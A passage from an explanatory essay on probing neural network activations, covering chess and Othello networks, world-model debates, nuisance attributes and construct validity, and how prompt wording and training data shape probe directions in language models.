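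The decline resembles the fading concepts in AlphaZero and has the same possible explanations, so it doesn't show that anything alien replaced the human concepts. A high score in early layers is also less impressive for a concept like control of the centre, which may be fairly easy to predict from the pieces on a few squares. Lomasov and colleagues note that the network is rated 2750 in standard chess but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. Whatever concepts it has learned seem to depend heavily on familiar positions.

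*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) starts with features that a separate model extracts from the network without concept labels. The researchers look at the squares where a feature is most active, write a chess rule to describe it, and measure the feature's precision and recall. If a feature is active on 100 squares and 90 satisfy the rule, its precision is 90%. If 300 squares satisfy the rule in total, its recall is 30%, so the feature covers only part of the concept. Reporting both numbers guards against naming a feature after its most striking examples. Three chess players also rated how consistent and complex the features were.

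Other work intervenes on the network, as premise 5 requires. Much of it uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner and others reported in 2024 that Leela's network had learned to look ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines this further in a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. That network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so researchers can replace one square's activations with those from an altered position and see how the move the network rates highest changes. Such experiments test whether the network performs a particular computation, which is a more specific claim than that a probe can detect a mate threat.

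Even a computation that affects the output may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) states in its subtitle that in Leela "learned priors override look-ahead". So a network could compute a good continuation and still play a different move that usually suits that kind of position. A behavioural test like those in the Hex study would record a failure, even though the network had done the relevant computation.

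Some interventions target much smaller parts of a network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Litman's study of Maia-3, a chess network with only 5 million parameters. Litman disabled parts of the network and found a single component that suppresses aimless knight moves. The same paper describes Karvonen's work on Chess-GPT, which learned only from lists of moves. Karvonen found that Chess-GPT represents the board and uses that representation in its computations. AlphaZero receives the location of each piece as input, but Chess-GPT has to compute it from the moves.

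## Othello: how the definition of a concept decides the result

Othello is the board game in which researchers have most closely studied networks that, like Chess-GPT, see only a list of moves. Two papers, from 2022 and 2023, probed the same Othello network for the contents of the board. Linear probes did poorly in the first paper and worked almost perfectly in the second, mainly because the two papers labelled the squares differently.

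### The game and the network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. The player to move must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who has no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

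Flipping makes it hard to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Suppose a game opens with C5, C6, D6. Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against the black one on E5, so D5 turns black. White's disc on C6 traps D5 diagonally against E4, so it turns white again. Black's disc on D6 then traps D5 against D4, and it turns black. The disc on D5 has changed colour three times, although neither player played on that square.

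Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each of its eight layers computes 512 activations per move. Moves are input as arbitrary symbols, one for each of the 60 squares outside the four in the centre. The input contains nothing about the layout of the board, the colours or the rules. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn.

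On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained a second network without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games outside its training data, the second network's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

### Black, white or empty

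Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear, with one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Training the network improved the linear probe's accuracy only slightly but greatly improved the non-linear probe's. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

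*LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, an essay on what such networks learn, objects that non-linear probes are so good at learning patterns that a probe's success may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents, which is the worry behind premise 2. The test on the untrained network answers much of this objection. The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong there, so it could not reconstruct the board from traces of the moves. But the test doesn't rule out a milder version of the objection, that the trained network computed something slightly different from the colours and the probe did the last step of the computation.

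### Editing the board

After the moves C5, C6, D6, White has two legal moves, C4 and E6. If the disc on D5 were white instead of black, White could also play B5, D3, D7 and F5. So if an intervention makes the network treat D5 as white, it should predict exactly these four additional moves.

Li and colleagues intervened in this way, adjusting the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe's output for one chosen square changed to the new colour. Editing one layer was not enough. In one example they show, the next layer restored the disc's original colour. They therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last.

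To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the edited board and took the same number of the network's most likely moves. They counted each illegal move in this list and each legal move missing from it as an error. In the example, a network that ignored the edit could make up to eight errors, by listing four illegal moves and missing four legal ones. Over 1,000 test cases, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, while its predictions from before the edit would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game can reach the edited board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

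This is strong evidence for premise 5. The rules of Othello determine which moves should appear and disappear, so just disrupting the network would not produce such scores. The unreachable boards also rule out the possibility that the network was recalling positions from its training.

### Mine, yours or empty

Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and the rules are the same for both with the colours swapped. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe on Li and colleagues' network classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75.0% with the old colour labels.

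The opening C5, C6, D6 shows how the two labellings differ.

| Moves so far | To move | D5, by colour | D5, by player | D4, by colour | D4, by player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black | white | yours | black | mine |
| C5 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| C5, C6 | Black | white | yours | black | mine |
| C5, C6, D6 | White | black | yours | black | yours |

D5 changes colour with every move but is "yours" throughout. D4 is always black, but its other label changes with every move.

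To see why this matters for a linear probe, let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc is then m × p, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. Black discs have (m, p) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which is the exclusive-or pattern again. If the activations contain m and p as directions, a linear probe can read m perfectly, but no weighted sum of the two gives the colour. A hidden layer can combine m and p, so the non-linear probe had probably read both from the network and computed the colour itself.

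Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by simple steering. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations in every layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit, so it worked as well as the more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left only 0.02 errors. The probe's directions therefore worked for both reading and steering, which the theory of linear representation does not guarantee. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports near-perfect edits with directions from linear probes.

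The relative labels also fit how the network processes moves. Transformers contain attention heads, which gather information from earlier parts of the input. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting this direction for one flipped disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board on which that disc had not flipped.

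A separate probe for each square may still miss part of the structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, which separate linear probes do not account for.

### How much the moves give away

A probe can get many squares right even if the network has never computed a flip. Garg measured how many by predicting the board from move summaries that leave out flips. The most detailed summary records, for each square, whether anyone has played there, which player and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would be if discs never flipped. After the moves C5, C6 and D6, that board is wrong only about D5.

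This summary gives a floor of 0.80 for the colour labels and 0.81 for the relative ones. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The linear colour probe therefore recovers (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30 of the headroom.

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
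| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

(Garg calculated the shares from unrounded scores, which is why the last one is not 0.95.)

The linear probe, with an accuracy of 0.74, may have learned almost nothing about colour. About 46% of the squares in Garg's test positions were empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of each piece at random would score 0.46 + 0.54 / 2 = 0.73.

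The choice of floor also matters for the linear colour probe. If the simple features are only the move number and the position of the square, the floor drops to 0.62 and the probe recovers 33% of the headroom. The choice hardly affects the relative probe, which recovers 96% of the headroom above that floor and 92% above the stricter one. Garg notes that a summary that used rules of thumb to guess flips would raise the floor further.

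The 45% for the non-linear probe needs more caution, because it probably reflects the probe's training more than the network. Reported accuracies differ between studies because the researchers used different layers and amounts of training data. Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original studies used, and read the colours from the fifth layer. Li and colleagues' best non-linear probe, on the seventh layer, was right 98.3% of the time. Measured against Garg's floor, that would be about 92% of the headroom, although the test positions were different. With Garg's small training set, the linear probe for relative labels still scored 98.6%, as one would expect if it had less to learn.

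### Where the network uses the board

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello networks in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and found nearly the same gap between the labellings. Linear probes were 75.8% accurate for colours and 99.5% accurate for relative labels. The researchers then edited the network's representation of the board in one layer at a time. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the predicted moves, even though linear probes were close to their most accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has finished computing the board by the middle layers and chooses its moves from that version.

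A network with a single layer predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from its activations, but editing the board state in those activations did not change its predictions to match. The network therefore seems not to use the board information that the probe finds, although a network with four layers did use it.

Even the full-sized network may not always use the whole board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which all 64 squares were right with the first layer at which the predicted moves were right. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut such as predicting the empty squares could work. But editing the network's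 representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions to match, with only 0.11 errors on average. They suggest that the network runs more than one computation in parallel.

### Is it a world model?

Othello-GPT became well known because of a debate about language models. Some researchers think a network trained to predict sequences learns only statistical regularities, while others think it can learn a model of the world that produced the sequences.

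Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) define it as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever generates the data, which in Othello is the board. They argue that this definition resolves part of the dispute because it doesn't require the network to simulate the effects of possible moves. By this standard Othello-GPT has a world model, and they note that other researchers have replicated the finding with other architectures and training methods.

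Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, also require that the network's output depend on its input by way of the world model's state, and that this state not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The editing experiments are relevant to the first condition, and Garg's floor is relevant to the second because it shows how much of the board can be worked out from the moves without computing flips.

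Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, instead tested whether an Othello network relies on the board when it learns something new, as it should if it has learned that the board is what matters. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample of games with these labels, and looked at the labels it predicted for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If the network relies on the board, two games that reach the same board by different moves should always get the same prediction, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones.

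A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not helped. In four other types of network, learning Othello raised the first score and lowered the second. Yet all these networks predicted legal moves about 90% of the time or more.

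All five types of network were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained some networks to output the board, their boards often had some squares wrong but allowed exactly the right legal moves. They conclude that the networks recover enough of the board to find the legal moves, rather than relying on the full board.

One reply is that this test examines what a network learns from further training, while probing and editing examine what it does now. Vafa and colleagues describe their question as different but related. Othello-GPT's activations can contain the whole board, and its predictions can depend on that board, even if the network learns something else in further training. A random label for each complete board is also hard to learn for a network that represents the squares separately.

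Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, such as predicting which colour has more discs. Networks that scored better on the random-label test also did better on these, so the test measures something of practical value. But these tasks are defined in terms of black and white, so they are harder for a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours", which would first have to combine each count with whose turn it is.

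The strongest conclusion that fits all the results is that Othello-GPT computes the board state and uses it to predict legal moves, but does not tend to rely on it when learning other tasks. People who expect a world model to transfer to new tasks can reasonably say that Othello-GPT lacks one.

### Many small rules

A related dispute is about how the network computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, describes many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 already belonged to that player before the move, and later layers have to correct it. According to the post, the network probably has no single compact algorithm for the board, only a large collection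 of such rules.

Commenters replied that a good algorithm might also look like this. A transformer of this kind cannot update the board after each move as a person can. When its third layer processes the latest move, it can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves, but the finished boards for those moves appear in later layers. Eight layers are too few to process up to 60 moves one by one. The model has to work out many flips in parallel from partial information, so a collection of local checks may be close to the best it can do.

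Singh, Wen and colleagues later made the rules more precise in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). To predict how active each neuron (an individual unit inside a layer) would be, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth layer, trees with at most four questions in a row predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7.

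Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes H3 legal. They compared positions containing that pattern with control positions, where the same square was legal because of a different pattern. Across all 60 squares, the predicted probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 when the pattern was present and 0.031 in the control positions. The difference supports the rules that the trees describe, but the network usually still predicted the legal move. They infer that the network has other mechanisms that their method misses.

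### Changing the rules and breaking them

The training data can decide whether a network treats the board consistently. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a study by Vafa and others in which a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

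Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear, so the same moves can lead to different boards. Probes fitted on ordinary Othello could edit the board in a variant almost as well as probes fitted on that variant, so the networks did not keep a separate set of directions for each game.

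In a third variant, the rules were the same but every square had a different symbol. The directions for the two versions were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After the best possible rotation of one set, the similarity rose to 0.98. This is well above the roughly 0.68 that rotation in 512 dimensions can achieve even with random directions, which suggests that the network learned one structure for the board that does not depend on the symbols.

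Cao and colleagues looked for signs that the network represents the rules of Othello. They divided illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap no discs, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds of illegal move apart. But the network has learned to predict legal moves, so a natural baseline for such a probe is how well the same moves can be classified using only the probability the network gave each one beforehand.

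Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, from how far the activations shift between one move and the next. This measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was about 75% with the best of eight sparse autoencoders, which are trained without concept labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They have not yet intervened on any of these signals, so we don't know whether the network uses them to follow the rules.

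## Telling a concept apart from what accompanies it

Suppose a probe on a language model scores restaurant reviews for good service. Reviewers who like the service usually like the food too, so good food is a nuisance attribute, distinct from good service but often found with it. Let T be 1 if the service was good and 0 if it was bad, and define N the same way for the food. Klein compares the scores T and T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, the scores are as follows.

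| Service | Food | T | T + 0.8N |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 1.8 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1.0 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.8 |
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so a cutoff at 0.9 classifies every review correctly with either score. But rewriting a review to praise the food instead of criticizing it leaves T unchanged and raises T + 0.8N by 0.8. Accuracy can't distinguish the two scores, even on held-out reviews in which service and food are unrelated. Premise 4, that no accompanying attribute explains the score, therefore needs a separate test.

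A probe can easily end up computing T + 0.8N. Suppose a layer's two activations are exactly T and N. The training data contain ten reviews with good service, nine of which praise the food, and ten with bad service, one of which praises the food. The averages of the two groups are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1). Their difference is (1, 0.8), and a probe with these weights computes T + 0.8N. The network keeps service and food perfectly separate here, so the mixture comes entirely from the choice of reviews. If half of each group had praised the food, the difference would have been (1, 0). (Concepts can also be mixed inside the network or linked by definition, which better data cannot fix.)

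### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call it a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute (the construct) that people take it to measure. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But someone who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Evidence that high scorers also strike their friends as tense, and that the scores are unrelated to career aims, would support the anxiety interpretation.

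Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish convergent evidence, which shows that different measures of the same construct agree, from discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. A 1930s test of social intelligence is their classic example of a test that failed. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with different kinds of tasks from a test of general mental alertness. The results were therefore no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

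Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), and Klein applies them to probes. Convergent evidence for a probe is that its score changes when the concept changes. Discriminant evidence is that the score does not depend on the nuisance when the concept stays fixed. The concept must stay fixed because good service and good food go together, so even a perfect score for service would correlate with food quality.

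### Probes that never saw the concept

An experiment on images shows how accurate a probe can be when it is trained without any examples of its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke fitted probes for 148 kinds of object to the activations of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For "horse", they used 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They ran this probe on more images without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing a horse. Then they trained a second probe to separate those 50 images from the original 50 without horses.

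The probes trained on mistakes averaged 74% accuracy on new images, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for each concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. The researchers infer that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from accompanying attributes, such as pasture in images of horses.

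This is probably true, but the experiment somewhat overstates it. A probe trained on horses selected the second probe's examples, so the second probe received information about horses indirectly. Some of those examples may have resembled horses in relevant ways, as a cow does. Both probes also used the same 50 images as negatives, which by itself makes their directions more alike.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose measures that give more direct evidence. Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy after the background of each test image is replaced with a random one. The segmentation score applies to linear probes, whose reading is a sum of contributions from different positions in the image. It is the share of the positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline.

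| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Fitted to object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Fitted to outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The standard probe is barely better than guessing on pictures with new backgrounds. The network itself may process these pictures poorly, because a horse pasted onto a random scene looks unnatural. That can't fully explain the result, though, since the probes fitted to outlines did better on the same pictures. Those probes only work for concepts that have an outline, such as a horse, and not for a concept like "old photograph".

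The difference of averages had the lowest hard accuracy, although Pahde and colleagues recommend it for measuring sensitivity. If 99 of 100 horse photos show grass, the one photo of a horse on a beach hardly changes the average. Adding training images improved the accuracy of the standard classifier but not of the difference of averages.

Another measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether harmless changes to an image, such as mirroring it or removing its colour, shift the activations along the concept direction. All the probes scored above 0.9 out of 1, but a random direction would also score close to 1, because it is nearly orthogonal to almost any shift.

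### Changing only the nuisance

Text is easier to edit than images, so Klein could change the nuisance directly. Klein tested four target-nuisance pairs in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair in each model, Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes, varying the layer and fitting method. In the training data, the nuisance matched the target 90% of the time. For example, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the natural rates in the collection of biographies (85% and 91%).

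Klein then needed pairs of texts that differed only in the nuisance. For restaurant reviews, people had already written such edits. For biographies, a language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. For Amazon reviews, it proposed rewordings such as "fails" for "doesn't work". Two language models then judged each pair without being told which text was the original or which attribute was supposed to differ. Klein kept only the pairs that both models accepted, from 41% of the food edits to 93% of the gender edits. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much a score moves when neither the target nor the nuisance changes.

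Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the score after a nuisance edit, divided by the average gap between the two target classes. It is 0.8 for the score T + 0.8N. The table gives its range among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Service | Food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
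| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Words like "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Words like "I" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

On Qwen, 65 of the 70 surgeon/nurse probes were equivalent to the best one. Yet changing only the person's gender moved these probes' scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 1% to 6%.

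A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its nuisance sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting. Convergent evidence did not identify the less sensitive probes either. When an edit changed the service, the most accurate service probes all responded with 84% to 119% of the full gap, but they differed widely in how much they also responded to the food.

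Results on Amazon reviews suggest that probes don't mainly pick up the nuisances that naturally accompany the target. Words like "not" appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while words like "I" are about equally common in both. But when Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance matched the target 90% of the time, the probes became more sensitive to "I" (typically 0.12 to 0.17) than to "not" (0.05 to 0.06). The probes' reliance on these words therefore came from the training data, which researchers can control.

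The exact figures depend on the quality of the edits, and one of the two judges was the language model that had written many of them. Klein tested the judges by planting errors in accepted edits. Each judge accepted at most 10% of the edits that reversed the reviewer's opinion and at most 18% of those that changed its strength. The results for "not" are the least certain, because replacing "not good" with "bad" can make an opinion harsher.

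### Better data and better selection

Training on decorrelated data, in which the nuisance is equally common with and without the target, removed most of the problem. The sensitivity of the most accurate probes fell to within 0.08 of zero for gender and both Amazon nuisances. For food it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 on Qwen. These figures are averages, in which changes in opposite directions can cancel, and a food edit still typically moved an individual review's service score by about a quarter of the gap. Part of this remaining effect may come from how the network stores service and food rather than from the data.

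Accuracy fell only slightly. Klein measured it as the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For the best Qwen probe, it fell from 0.966 to 0.924 for service and from 0.998 to 0.995 for occupation. These drops overstate the loss, because Klein tested each probe on data with the same correlation as its training data. When service and food usually match, a probe can predict service more accurately by using information about food. The larger drawback is that someone has to label the nuisance and find enough examples of rare combinations, such as male nurses.

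Researchers who can't rebalance their training data can still choose among probes more carefully. They usually pick the probe with the highest accuracy on examples reserved for this purpose. Klein instead picked the one that did best on examples where target and nuisance disagree, such as female surgeons and male nurses. On Qwen, this reduced sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.13 and to food from 0.69 to 0.54, while accuracy fell by only 0.001 and 0.012, respectively. When the candidates also included probes fitted after erasing the nuisance from the activations, the sensitivities fell further, to 0.03 and 0.34.

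This method needs labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. It is useful for choosing a probe but not for validating one, because a probe that detected only gender, and predicted "surgeon" for every woman and "nurse" for every man, would be right about every female surgeon and male nurse.

### When the prompt changes

The examples used to fit a probe also share a format, which can affect the direction as much as the concept does. Campbell and Fiske warned that every test score reflects both the attribute and the method of measuring it. For a language model, that method includes the prompt. In one study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when researchers measured both with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in another apparatus.

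In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined a direction meant to show whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually find this direction by subtracting the average activations on prompts that announce ordinary use from those on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six announcements of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs and added the same tasks to each pair. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

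The choice of announcements could reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. Two published studies reported correlations with opposite signs, both within this range. Four models are very few, but the trend for a given pair was largely the same on different test items, so it was not just noise. The sign also varied in two other model families.

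More test items would hardly improve the reliability of comparisons between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Noël estimated the reliability of a comparison at 0.018 with one pair of announcements. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited pairs of announcements would raise it to 0.54, below the conventional standard of 0.80. In OLMo-2, another model family whose models differed more, about ten pairs would be enough.

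Another problem was that the items labelled as tests were multiple-choice questions, while the others were real requests from users. A classifier that used only the words in the text ranked a test item above a request 99.3% of the time. Because this baseline was nearly perfect, a high probe score on these items was very weak evidence that the network represented the concept.

Whether a direction carries over to another prompt can also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes for the truth of simple statements, each presented either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" The directions for the two formats were almost orthogonal, while different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Orthogonal directions can both separate the same examples, so a probe could still carry over. But at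 some layers, probes fitted on the statements alone became much less accurate when the question was added.

The range of sentences in the training data also matters. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In early layers, these probes misclassified nearly all negated sentences. A probe that detects only whether the city belongs to the country would make the same mistake. It would classify "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false because Paris doesn't belong to Australia. If the training data contains no negated sentences, such a probe fits it as well as one that detects truth.

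In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After a prompt announcing that it was "opposite day", followed by examples of wrong answers, the direction ranked false answers above true ones. It may have tracked which answer suited the conversation, which is usually the true one.

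Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data. The new direction stayed correct under that prompt but not in some role-play conversations, such as one in which the model claimed to be a god. Answers to general science questions kept roughly their old scores in these conversations, but the scores for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. The researchers see this as a problem of construct validity. It is also possible that the network does treat false claims as true while playing a role, in which case the direction would correctly track what the network treats as true, even when it is false.

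### Building a test set

To test the probe for good service, researchers should first list the attributes that might accompany good service, such as good food, low prices, long reviews and the absence of words like "not". As with the floor, they should declare this list before they see any scores.

Every positive example then needs matched negatives, which lack the concept but have the same listed attributes. For example, if the concept is praise for the service, a long review that praises both the service and the food needs a match that is also long and praises the food but criticizes the service. The test set should contain equal numbers of all four combinations of praise and criticism for service and food, and the researchers should report the probe's accuracy on each. A probe that mostly detects praise for the food will do badly on the two combinations in which the review praises one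 and criticizes the other.

Matched reviews still differ in many small ways, so the test set should also include counterfactual pairs. Edits that change only the service give convergent evidence, edits that change only the food give discriminant evidence, and placebo edits provide a baseline. Researchers should report the typical size of the changes as well as their average, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

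For some concepts, such pairs are hard to make, as with the pinned queen in chess. Klein tried to test toxicity probes by swapping the group mentioned in online comments, but the judges rejected most of the swaps. If a comment says that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, replacing "gay" with "straight" changes the accusation. In such cases, matched negatives are the best available evidence.

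Finally, the test set needs wordings that weren't in the training data. A random split puts the same prompts and sentence patterns in both sets, so it can't show whether a direction depends on them. Researchers should keep whole prompts, sentence types and sources out of the training data and report a separate score for each. If they use some held-out examples to choose the probe, they need new ones for the final test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly argue that once a probe has trained on images with a particular alteration, its robustness to that alteration is no longer informative.

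### Nuisances nobody listed

A probe can pass all these tests and still respond to a nuisance that nobody tested. For example, if restaurants with good service also tend to be quiet, and nobody tested for noise, a probe meant to detect good service could detect quietness instead. Klein accepts that a probe's sensitivity to unexamined nuisances remains unknown. Campbell and Fiske argue more generally that results from a single procedure always fit an endless number of interpretations.

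The objection is correct, but it only limits what researchers can conclude from the tests. They can say that the score hardly depends on the food, but not that it measures only service. Cronbach and Meehl likewise treat validity as a matter of degree. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then, tentatively, at least 0.60², or 36%, of that variation reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity would then be between 36% and 84%, and finding another irrelevant influence on the scores could lower the upper limit.

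Researchers can also look for nuisances that they did not anticipate. Examples from a new source may break several accidental associations at once, including ones that nobody has named. A probe's worst errors can be informative too, as the positions with a capturable queen were for AlphaZero. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped which parts of an image contributed most to a probe's reading and found that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. The next test set can then include images of buildings without sky and of open sky without buildings.

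## Whether the network uses the concept

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which one property of the input was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it couldn't help a network choose an answer. Yet a probe on one of these networks told past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing.

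Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same whether or not tense varied in training. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information. Training improves a network's answers but may not remove information that those answers don't require, so activations can contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information.

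### Does representation require use?

Some researchers would still say that these networks represent tense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) follows the usual reasoning that if a classifier given only the activations can almost always determine whether a cat is present, the activations likely represent the cat.

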